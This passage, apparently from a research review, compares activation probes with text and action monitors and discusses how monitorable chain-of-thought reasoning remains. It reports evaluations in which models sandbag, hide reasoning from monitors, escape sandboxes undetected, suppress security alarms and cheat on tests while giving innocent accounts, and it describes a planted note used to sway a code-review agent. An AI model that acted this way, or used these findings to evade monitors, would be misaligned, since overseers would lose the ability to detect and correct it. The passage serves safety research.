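If both monitors used only the text, they would rank the prompts identically, so an AUROC of 0.7 for A would mean 0.3 for B and a coupling of 0. Latent Guard's coupling was 0.05 at the end of the request. Just before the reply it was 0.42, close to the 0.49 for the first-token refusal probability. All 38 readings that clearly beat the refusals had a coupling of at least 0.25.

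In one harmless prompt, the user asked for synonyms of "happy" that they could "murder" in an essay. Gemma 3 12B refused, and Latent Guard flagged the prompt just before the reply but not at the end of the request. Llama 3 8B answered, and Latent Guard flagged the prompt at the end of the request but not just before the reply.

Part of the gain from 32% to 44% may also come from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched replies for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. Of 135 sampled replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. More accurate refusal labels would raise the refusals' score and make that score harder for the probes to match.

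The result also depends on the mix of prompts. The models refused only 4.7% of requests reworded to include a persuasive justification, and most of the activation monitors caught more. The models refused 64.8% of requests reworded only on the surface, such as in spelling or dialect, and most monitors that read the end of the request caught fewer. Mishra and colleagues did not test probes that combine many tokens, the kind that did best on long prompts to Gemini.

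Their study is good evidence that a simple probe may add little to the output, but it doesn't show that the logits are an independent check. The first-token refusal probability caught only about 6% of the harmful prompts that the models answered. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, argues that only those prompts matter, since no monitor is needed when the model refuses. In Karne's tests, both text classifiers and activation probes did worse on them than on prompts the models refused. With the most indirect wording, two probes caught about 70% of the requests that Gemma 4 31B refused and just over 20% of those it answered.

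Mishra and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial classifier that receives only the prompt and a written definition of harm. It did much better, catching 66.8% of the harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate, including about half of those the models answered. Its developer hasn't published its size or training data, and every check requires a call to an outside service.

### What a record of actions shows

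These studies concern requests, which a monitor can judge before the model does anything. An agent, however, may do harm by running a command that nobody asked for. An action monitor can catch such a command without access to the weights or the reasoning. A command that wipes a database is dangerous however the model explains it, and a fixed rule may be enough to block it.

Action monitoring works less well when the harm depends on what the model knew or intended. Bürger and colleagues give the example of sandbagging on a test of dangerous abilities, where the only outward sign is false answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions and deliberately gets 40 of those wrong. It scores 50, the same as a model that knows only half the answers. The logits might reveal the difference if the right answer were consistently the second most likely, with a probability close to that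 of the wrong answer given. But a model that has already chosen a wrong answer may give the right one almost no probability.

Omissions are also hard to detect. If an agent reviews a program with four security holes and reports three, its log contains three correct findings. To notice the omission, the monitor has to find the fourth hole itself, so it must be about as good at the task as the agent. A plan for next week may leave no trace in this week's actions, though it could appear in the reasoning or the activations.

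*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) measured how much worse monitors perform without the reasoning of models that run the same layers several times for each token. Monitors that saw only the final answers did much worse than monitors that saw the reasoning or the whole exchange. On some tasks, the answer-only monitors also lost more performance as the number of loops rose. In a few examples the researchers examined, the answers had become shorter or no longer included an explanation. The "actions" in this study were answers to questions, so the result is a poor guide to how well a monitor would catch a destructive command.

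A monitor that reads actions may detect harm too late, even when the evidence is clear. Software can hold each command until the monitor approves it, which slows the agent down but prevents the harm if a single command is recognisably dangerous. If the harm builds up over twenty ordinary-looking commands, the monitor may not detect it until the fifteenth, after the first fourteen have run. The operator can restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't take back data the agent has sent to someone else.

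## Whether activations reveal more than the text does

A probe can add to a good text monitor only if the activations reveal something that the text doesn't. A high score doesn't prove that they do. Suppose a probe predicts that a model will give in when a user doubts its answer. It may be detecting that the model is unsure, which the text doesn't show, or that the question is obscure and the user sounds confident, which anyone could tell from the conversation. Activations encode the text very well, so the probe can succeed either way.

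If the probe uses only information that is in the text, a better text monitor should be able to match it, and that monitor would also work for customers who don't have the weights. But a text monitor may never match a probe that depends on something specific to the model, even with improvements.

### Two models reading the same question

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, call these two kinds of information public and private. Public information is what any model could pick up from a question, such as its subject. Private information is specific to one model, such as whether it has managed to recall a fact. To separate them, the researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read that model's own activations, and others read the activations of a different model given the same question.

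On the full test sets, probes on a model's own activations had little or no advantage over probes on another model's. But the three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe that had only learned when Gemma answers correctly would therefore usually predict correctly whether Llama does too.

Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Probes on a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still had none in mathematics. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if those layers retrieve facts from the model's memory.

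Choosing these questions puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model will succeed now points to the wrong prediction. The same is true in mathematics, where the outside probes still did about as well, so the selection probably doesn't explain the whole advantage on factual questions.

### Running the same text again

In October 2026, Oldfield, Im and colleagues made a closer comparison in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They kept the model and the type of monitor fixed and changed only the setting in which the model processed the text.

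Their first task tested sycophancy. A model read a forum post whose author asked whether they had behaved badly, read the user's opinion, and answered A or B. In the second task, an agent had to accept or reject a pull request, which is a proposed change to code. A note planted in the data said that a human had already approved the change and included instructions to accept it. The researchers ran each case with and without the hint, meaning the user's opinion or the planted note. The monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without it.

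The monitor was a small LoRA adapter that switched on after the model had answered. It could draw on the model's stored state for the whole exchange, so the result didn't depend on choosing the right layer or token, as it would with a linear probe. The researchers trained one version on the original runs and a separate version on each of three controls:

- In the paraphrased control, another model had reworded the text but kept its meaning.
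- In the serialised control, the wording was the same, but the whole exchange was packed into a single user message.
- In the system-prompted control, the wording and layout were the same, but an opening note told the model that this was a replay.

Every version had to predict what the model had done in the original run. The table gives the AUROCs for sycophancy.

| What the prediction is based on | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
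|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| System-prompted control | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Serialised control | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased control | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Asking the model, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The original run gave the best predictions for all four models, but its lead over the strongest control was only 0.004 to 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B, the lead could be due to chance. The pull-request task worked only with the two smaller models, because the larger ones accepted almost every change or rejected almost all of them. On that task, the original run scored 0.94 for Qwen and 0.80 for Gemma, each about 0.01 ahead of the best control.

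The answer margin is the difference between the two answers' logits in the original run. If the model gave the hinted answer a probability of 55%, the hint may well have decided the answer, but at 99% the model would probably have chosen it anyway. The margin scored 0.92 to 0.96 on sycophancy, so knowing how close the decision was is enough to achieve most of what the trained monitor did there. It was much less reliable on pull requests, where it scored 0.56 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma.

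In each control, the monitor still reads the activations of the same model, which has processed nearly the same text again. The small gap therefore shows that activations from rerunning the text can largely replace the originals. An operator who saved only the text could run it through the model later and lose little. The result doesn't show that an outside reader could do as well from the text alone. The models answered without a chain of thought, so the experiment also can't show whether activations add anything to written reasoning.

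### Cases that change with the wording

In 13% to 17% of the sycophancy test cases, paraphrasing the post flipped the correct label, because the hint changed the model's answer with one wording but not with the other. These cases are the most informative, because a monitor that used only the post's meaning would give both wordings the same score and get one of them wrong. To get both right, a monitor needs to use either the exact wording or how the model processed it.

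Oldfield and colleagues tested their finished monitors on the original wording of these cases. Every method did worse than on cases with stable labels, but the monitor trained on original runs had the highest average AUROC for all four models, often with a noticeably larger lead than before. The serialised and system-prompted controls also had the exact wording, so wording alone can't explain that lead. The answer margin did badly, scoring up to 0.275 lower than on the stable cases. Many of the cases tested here are probably close decisions, which a measure of closeness can't easily tell apart.

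The evidence is limited because each test set had only about 125 to 170 such cases, but another experiment with Qwen3 14B supports the same conclusion. The monitor saw the model answer without a hint and had to predict whether a hint would have changed the answer. Access to the original run helped again, even though the model had not yet processed the hint.

### Probing the monitor instead of the model

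A text monitor is usually a language model itself, so a probe can also read the monitor's activations while it examines an agent's transcript. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, August 2026) applies this method to transcripts from coding agents, using Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B as monitors. In 150 of the transcripts the agent had done the task honestly, and in 100 it had cheated while its reasoning text gave an innocent account of the work.

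The two monitors' stated verdicts separated the groups poorly, with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.69. Linear probes on the same monitors' activations, read just before the verdict, reached 0.94 and 0.98. The probes did not use the activations of the agents that cheated, so the result is evidence only of how the monitors processed a transcript that anyone could read, not of what the agents' own activations encoded.

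Shiromani and Richter's results suggest that the monitors failed to recognise the cheating, rather than recognising it and not reporting it. They added a command that deleted the tests, an unmistakable act of sabotage, to 20 cheating runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the monitor, flagged all 20, whether the accompanying explanation was innocent or honest. If innocent wording kept a monitor from reporting what it had recognised, it should have done so here too. In a set of 25 cheating runs with innocent explanations, Sonnet 4.6 flagged 20 of the 21 in which the agent had touched the grading code and none of the other four.

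The verdicts evidently followed the actions when the actions were clear. When the actions were ambiguous, the monitor may have judged the run to be honest, in which case it had no hidden knowledge to report. The control can't rule this out, because the probe's advantage was on the ambiguous runs. Its other weaknesses are that the 20 runs already scored 0.85 on average before the sabotage and that Claude is not one of the models the researchers probed.

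A more ordinary explanation for the gap is that the probes had learned from labelled examples of honest and dishonest runs, while the monitors had only instructions. OpenAI researchers found a similar gap with a version of GPT-4o in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They asked the model whether a passage contained violence or harassment, whether an answer was correct, or whether a film review was positive, and compared its replies with probes on its activations. Asking was a reasonable approach when labels were scarce, but probes could do substantially better with enough labels. A model has no obvious reason to conceal its judgement of a film review, so a probe's greater accuracy than a model's verdict is weak evidence of concealment.

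The probe's signal still has some value despite the labels. Shiromani and Richter also trained probes only on versions of the cheating runs with candid reasoning, then tested them on the innocent versions of other runs. Both probes scored 0.86, so they weren't just recognising the style of the innocent accounts. With the reasoning removed, the smaller model's probe reached at most 0.78, compared with 0.73 for a monitor that read only the actions. Most of the probe's advantage therefore depended on the reasoning text, even though that text had misled the monitors.

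### Tasks on which reading the reasoning falls short

A text monitor can also miss information that is in the text. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks about chains of thought that were meant to be hard for a monitor that only reads them. They tested GPT-5.2, with and without labelled examples, against several probes and a word-frequency classifier called TF-IDF. TF-IDF weights each word by how often it appears in a text and how rare it is in others. It ignores word order and has no access to the activations.

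In one task, the monitor had to predict whether Qwen3 32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Qwen often rechecks its answers, so it may continue for another page after a sentence that sounds final. The researchers let the model continue from each point 50 times and kept only the points where at least 45 continuations had the same outcome. They also balanced the length of the reasoning across the two outcomes, since a long chain of thought is more likely to be near its end.

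All the probes had AUROCs above 0.90, even when trained on quite different kinds of problems. GPT-5.2 scored worse than guessing in the same conditions. Even when it could give a confidence score, it predicted a stop in 93% of cases, although only half were stops. The word-frequency classifier also did far better than GPT-5.2, so the words themselves contained a usable signal. A strong language model's failure to use that signal doesn't prove that it was hidden.

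Probes or a word-frequency classifier beat the GPT-5.2 monitors on six of the nine tasks. Across the seven main tasks, only the word-frequency classifier and an attention probe scored significantly above chance on unfamiliar data.

Monitors that read activations did better than those that read text on a task about deference to authority. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions after the user said that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and the monitor had to tell whether this hint had changed Qwen's answer. The hint always pointed to the correct option. Earlier, when the researchers allowed wrong hints, text monitors reached AUROCs above 0.96, often by checking whether Qwen's answer was right.

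On familiar kinds of questions, GPT-5.2 had a g-mean² of 0.77 and the probes scored 0.60 to 0.66. On questions about everyday physical tasks, GPT-5.2 without examples fell to 0.46, and a classifier based on word frequencies fell from 0.65 to 0.40. The attention probe scored 0.67 on these questions, which suggests it had found something more general than the wording. But this second test covered only 20 questions, so it needs repeating.

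The sycophancy task used forum posts like those in Oldfield's study, but here Qwen reasoned in writing. On familiar posts, a linear probe scored 0.809 and GPT-5.2 with examples scored 0.825. Both fell to about chance when the question was whether a comment was sarcastic. A baseline that measured only how uncertain Qwen was during its reasoning had an AUROC of 0.83, which fits the strong results for the answer margin. Both studies may partly be measuring uncertainty rather than sycophancy.

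No method could reliably tell whether a chain of thought led to an answer that Qwen gives often or rarely. A single run may not contain that information, either in its text or in its activations. GPT-5.2 did better than most probes at guessing whether a chain of thought was unusually long for its question, apparently because it could estimate how much reasoning the question needed.

Ivanova and colleagues later reduced the set to five tasks. They concluded that methods trained for a particular task can do well, but that off-the-shelf methods and ordinary language-model monitors generalise poorly. A monitor's training data may therefore matter as much as which part of the model it reads.

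### Describing activations in words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Some newer tools use a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences or answer questions about them, but this makes it harder to tell whether an answer came from the activations or from the describing model's own training. If a tool is given the activations for "United States" and outputs that the currency is the dollar, it may have extracted that fact from the activations, or it may have extracted only the country's name and added the currency from its training.

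*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods for putting activations into words with a baseline that received the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline was right 64% of the time on six sets of factual questions. A method trained to answer questions about activations also scored 64%, and an untrained method called Patchscopes scored 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 68%, the trained method 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

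The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as the trained method on most question sets. A method could therefore score well on these tests by recovering the prompt, which the operator already has.

A better test needs facts that only one of the models has been trained on. Li and colleagues invented people with imaginary countries, foods and games, and trained the model under study on these facts. Neither method recovered any of them. When they trained the describing model on the facts instead, it gave the invented details in 12% to 50% of cases, depending on the method and the question, even though the model it was meant to describe had never been trained on them. An investigator who relied on those descriptions would have wrongly concluded that the model under study had learned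 the facts.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested more recent tools on unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread code that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names "max" and "min" had misled the model, as the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

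Claude Opus 4.8 read such transcripts and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour, first on its own and then with one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models under study. They also didn't help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, or after an overnight automated search for better ways to use them.

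The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already in the transcript, but almost never connected them. One tool's output described that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The same kinds of tools have helped investigators examine models that researchers had trained to hide something. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, a tool may find that word in the activations even though it never appears in the conversation. The activations reveal more than the text in this case because training put the secret into the weights. But the training may also have made the secret unusually easy to detect, as it may have with Anthropic's sleeper agents.

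Karvonen and colleagues could include only behaviour that someone can explain by editing the prompt. An investigator wouldn't need activations to explain such behaviour, because running the edited prompt gives the answer. Tools that read activations would be more valuable for questions such as whether an unstated suspicion of being tested had affected a model's behaviour. The tools' failure on the easier questions is discouraging, but it doesn't rule out success on this harder one.

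### When a probe shows that a model knows something

A developer who says that a model "knows" something it hasn't written needs to compare the probe with a text monitor on the same runs, without shortcuts such as length or a wrong answer that reveals the hint. Both should also learn from the same labels. Otherwise, the comparison may only measure the benefit of training examples, as it may have done for the probes on Qwen monitors.

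A strong text baseline takes more than one prompt to one language model. Without a baseline that counted words, GPT-5.2's failure to predict when Qwen would stop reasoning would have looked like evidence that the activations held information missing from the text. A reasonable set of baselines would include a classifier trained on the text, a capable language model given labelled examples, and simple measures such as word frequencies. If the claim is that the probe reads something beyond the model's uncertainty, the answer margin should be a baseline too.

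The monitors should also be compared at the same false-positive rate. Suppose a probe catches 90% of bad runs and flags 5% of harmless ones, while a text monitor catches 75% and flags 1%. Lowering the text monitor's threshold until it also flags 5% might raise its recall to 90%. Ivanova and colleagues saw a case of this when they predicted whether Gemma would use a command to shut itself down after repeated criticism. Two of the probes had much better g-mean² scores than GPT-5.2, but the AUROCs were similar, so the difference came mostly from badly chosen thresholds.

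An average over all runs can also hide a real advantage of reading activations. In the data that Shiromani and Richter used, the actions alone revealed about 77% of the cheating, so any competent monitor would score well on most of it. Suppose 90% of bad runs are obvious from the text, and a probe raises recall on the other 10% from 40% to 60%. Overall recall rises by only two percentage points, although the probe catches a third of the bad runs that the text monitor misses in that 10%.

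## Whether dangerous reasoning still has to be written down

How much a probe can add to a text monitor depends partly on how much thinking a model can do without writing. According to the necessity argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a model has to write out its reasoning when a task is hard enough. For OpenAI's models before September 2026, the threshold was a task that takes a person about three or four minutes. For GPT-6 Astra, released that month, the threshold is probably somewhere between eight minutes and an hour.

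### The no-CoT time horizon

Researchers measure this limit as a no-CoT time horizon. They collect tasks with estimates of how long people need for them, have the model answer without a chain of thought, and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*s*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. One fit for Astra has a horizon of 18.7 minutes and an *s* of 0.55. On that curve, Astra succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of a minute and a half, and about a third of the time on tasks of an hour.

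UK AISI used problems from mathematics competitions, and its times are estimates for a student who is good at competition mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the institute's estimate as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives an estimate of about 40 minutes by December, compared with at most six for earlier models.

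UK AISI warned that contamination may have inflated its original figure. If Astra's training data included the problems or close variants, the model may have remembered some answers instead of working them out.

An independent estimate makes it less likely that contamination is the whole explanation. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) covers 37 benchmarks, which include puzzles, programming and science as well as mathematics. It estimates Astra's horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra improved on almost all the benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, it scored 92% without written reasoning, while the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 28%. Part of the gain may come from a new prompt, used only with Astra, that helped it answer immediately.

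However, the independent figure depends on a large assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the data contained too few failures to show where the curve falls. A fit to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with practically no upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes. When they instead left out the benchmarks on which Astra's success hardly varied, the horizon was 9 minutes.

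A reader objected that the original curve doesn't predict total failure on the imaginary tasks. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, such as sudoku, so it would surely fail at some tasks that take days. That seems reasonable, but it means the estimate could be several times too high or too low.

The limit also varies widely between kinds of task. Sixteen benchmarks each gave a usable horizon, from 15 seconds for a number puzzle to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a log of actions. The median was two or three minutes, which is probably too low for Astra as a whole because it leaves out the benchmarks that Astra nearly solved. Nobody knows which of these tasks most resembles planning sabotage.

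Readers of the estimate disagreed about how dangerous such a horizon would be. One argued that even four minutes is long enough for a person to consider escaping and think of harmless-looking ways to find out how. Another thought that even an hour would be too short for serious long-term planning against good monitors, if AI companies were reasonably competent.

An agent on a long job can have many short, unwritten thoughts, which is a reason for more concern. But it can't easily join them into one long thought without writing something in the text or a file, because unwritten results only move upward through the layers. The 50% success standard also overstates the model's ability if a plan has to work on the first attempt, since Astra's estimated horizon for 80% success is only about a minute and a half.

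A model can benefit from extra text that contains none of its reasoning. Adding 500 meaningless counting numbers to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The numbers gave the network more positions at which to compute. They made little difference on most of the other benchmarks tested.

### Recurrent depth

A developer can also raise the limit with recurrent depth, a design in which the model runs some of its layers several times for each token. For example, a 60-layer network that runs its middle 20 layers three times passes each token through 100 layers of computation, without having more weights or writing more text.

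Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that Gemma 3's opaque serial depth, the number of steps it can run in sequence between points that people can read, is at most about 11,700. If Gemma ran its whole stack of layers three times per token, the limit would be roughly 35,000. The model could then do longer calculations without writing them down, which would weaken the necessity argument.

Astra reportedly uses a version of this design. After The Information reported that OpenAI was trying a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking, Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that the technique might make monitoring difficult or impossible. In the debate that followed, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report such changes.

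Recurrent depth moves computation from the text into the network. A probe can read the residual stream after each repetition, so the network in the example produces 100 readable states per token instead of 60. The design therefore strengthens the case for reading activations rather than text. A developer would still have to check a probe on every repetition, because the same layer may hold different information each time it runs. Customers without the weights couldn't use a probe to replace the evidence lost from the text.

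### GPT-6 Astra without pressure to hide

A longer horizon shows what a model could leave unwritten, so OpenAI also tested what Astra leaves out in practice by rerunning its earlier monitorability evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor, and Astra was not told to avoid detection. Monitors that read the reasoning still did much better than monitors that read only actions. But at most lengths of reasoning, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, whether the monitor read only the reasoning or the full context.

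Most of the decline came from reasoning that was very short or missing. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, most of the gap disappeared. OpenAI concluded that Astra has less need to write out its reasoning and less of a tendency to do so.

Astra was harder to monitor than Sol on two tests, even when it wrote as much. One test concerned destructive actions, and the other examined whether a patient's opinion affected the model's answer to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning presented them as independent judgements. The same problem appeared in the thyroid diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied, and longer reasoning is unlikely to solve it.

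Action-only monitors did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of this improvement is good news for operators who can't see the reasoning, because on two tests Astra's answers more often acknowledged the hint that had influenced them. In a test that involved leaking confidential figures, however, Astra was easier to catch only because it hid the leak less skilfully than Sol did. OpenAI attributes some of the other gains to mistakes by the monitor. A more skilful successor could easily reverse part of the improvement.

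A strong model also misses a lot when it monitors actions alone. In one benchmark from the independent estimate, Astra monitored for sabotage without reasoning of its own. At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, it caught 99% of cases when it saw the monitored model's reasoning and actions, but 54% when it saw only the actions.

### What happened when OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection

In its other tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave and, in some cases, to keep the monitor from noticing. The table gives recall for two kinds of misbehaviour: attacking a planted target, which Astra seldom did unless told to, and sandbagging on 50 software tasks and a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects.

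| Misbehaviour and monitor | No instruction to hide | Told to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, CoT-only monitor | 100% | Well below 100% |
| Attack, full-context monitor | 100% | 100% |
| Sandbagging on software tasks, production monitor with full context | Under 50% | 2.1% |
| Sandbagging on multiple-choice questions, production monitor with full context | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The CoT-only monitor's recall on the attack also fell substantially when OpenAI merely told Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning. Some successful attacks contained no written reasoning, even at the highest reasoning settings, so this kind of attack evidently didn't require any. The full-context monitor caught all of these attacks because the actions were so incriminating.

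The same pattern appeared in simulated sabotage of OpenAI's own code. Astra was much better than Sol at evading a monitor that read only the chain of thought, especially at low reasoning settings and with step-by-step guidance. It almost never succeeded against a monitor that had access to everything. OpenAI designed this monitor for high recall with little concern for false alarms, so monitoring in an ordinary deployment might not work as well. Astra also sometimes kept the company's production system from raising its most urgent alarm, which pages the security team.

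In another test, Astra had to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach. It often evaded the CoT-only monitor when it reasoned briefly. When it reasoned more, it was more likely to mention the hidden task, and it never evaded the full-context monitor.

Sandbagging is more troubling because the actions don't reveal it. On the multiple-choice questions, both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to underperform. A monitor that read only the chain of thought and was designed to detect sandbagging caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate errors, even when Sol was told to hide them. It caught less than 11% of Astra's, and none of Astra's sandbagging on the software tasks. OpenAI writes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

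These results don't show how often Astra would sandbag on its own. When OpenAI told Astra about the monitor but didn't ask it to hide, it did not become harder to catch in the multiple-choice test. But developers use tests of dangerous abilities partly to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a low score is weaker evidence of safety if the model can sandbag undetected.

The monitorability tests have a similar weakness. On coding tasks that a model could complete only by cheating, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less of Astra's cheating when the prompt told Astra to be less monitorable. Asking it to be more monitorable did not help. If a model controlled its reasoning this way during testing, developers could misjudge how much their monitors would catch later.

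### Control over the reasoning text

Astra's success against CoT-only monitors is consistent with its scores on CoT-Control, where 13 models had scored between 0.1% and 15.4% in March 2026. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the test's instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%.

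The improvement appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction that OpenAI tested. In its own evaluation, UK AISI measured compliance of 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, and again found that control weakened over longer stretches. In at least one case, Astra answered correctly even though its text had nothing to do with the question. The question was trivia, which a model may be able to answer from memory.

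The low scores in March reassured OpenAI, but that reassurance no longer applies to Astra. However, leaving out a word is much easier than solving a problem while appearing to think about something else.

OpenAI tested the harder skill with mathematics problems that Astra could solve only by writing between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra had to work on one secretly during an ordinary software task and hide the numerical answer in its code. Sol almost always failed some of these problems when it had to work secretly, although it could usually solve them otherwise. Astra solved them, but the full-context monitor detected the mathematics every time. OpenAI therefore found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task depends on inside unrelated text.

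This is the best recent evidence for the necessity argument. Work that took thousands of tokens still had to appear in a form that a monitor could recognise. But the monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, which stands out in a software project. A harmful plan might consist mostly of ordinary engineering, with only one short step that reveals its purpose. If that step fits within the no-CoT horizon, the model could write pages of useful reasoning without mentioning it. OpenAI's conclusion that evasion is largely limited to tasks that don't need reasoning is therefore somewhat too optimistic, because evasion depends on whether the incriminating step has to be written down.

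The reasoning that Astra does write has also become less clear. UK AISI found it more compressed than Sol's or GPT-5.5's, with more phrases of uncertain meaning, although people could generally follow it. Some preliminary evidence suggested that it became less legible later in a long task. OpenAI's public interface gives outside evaluators summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

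### Evidence beyond Astra

UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts and concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless developers intervened. The institute then tested new models for the properties that oversight depends on. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that some of them were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

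According to 凤凰网科技, UK AISI had models try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with 32% for an unnamed newer model and under 15% for earlier models.

The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs across the tests. If the model refused about as often in the weakest sandbox, roughly 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. UK AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions, so the high rate of undetected escapes applies mainly to easy ones.

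These findings qualify OpenAI's encouraging results with full-context monitors. Recent models have also become better at evading monitors that read only actions, so an operator can't assume that actions will reveal what the reasoning leaves out. However, UK AISI's test used no reasoning text, so it doesn't show how many of the evasions a full-context monitor would have caught.

Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that in October, Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher on CoT-Control than all current models, including Astra. Nobody had noticed this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet. Gemini models, including weaker ones, generally have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's do.

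### Greater ability as an explanation

OpenAI thinks Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor mainly because the model is more capable. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct training pressure on the reasoning text, and quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain the rise in controllability. It found that controllability rose along with the model's ability to work without a chain of thought, and is still investigating the cause.

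In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for causes at several stages of development at OpenAI. They studied controllability and the ability to reason without a chain of thought, which are both imperfect substitutes for measuring monitorability directly. Part of their answer concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any training in reasoning:

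perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, which falls to 4 if the probability is one in four.

Models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without a chain of thought. This makes sense, because to predict the token after "the answer is", a model must already have worked out the answer. If the relationship holds, improving base models will also make them less dependent on written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes had the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

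The main objection is that Astra's jump is too large for that trend. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, agrees that lower perplexity consistently goes with more reasoning outside the text. But according to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written digest of the post, Astra is about 6.6 standard deviations above the line earlier models follow on one benchmark. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is about eight standard deviations above the line on another.

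OpenAI's trend line includes Astra, which makes Astra look more typical than it is, because an extreme point at the end of a short series pulls the line towards itself. Leaving Astra out is a fairer way to test whether its result could have been expected from earlier models, although a standard deviation calculated from so few models is uncertain.

Recurrent depth could account for some of the excess, and draganover points to looped designs as an additional cause. This is compatible with much of what OpenAI has said. Its statement about architecture is about controllability, while the objection is about the ability to work without writing. OpenAI's study found that architecture can affect that ability. The two positions conflict only if the extra ability also explains the extra control, as the correlation OpenAI found might suggest.

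Capability alone doesn't explain controllability very well, since an older Gemini model is more controllable than every newer one. Reinforcement learning reduced controllability in the models that OpenAI studied in March, but Astra's controllability increased during the same kind of training. Something about the training or its data has presumably changed, and text written by other models is one possible cause. If the data is the cause, that would be better for developers than a pure effect of capability, because they could change the data without making the model less capable.

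Developers may also be able to train a model to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards reasoning according to how much it reveals about the model's own output:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

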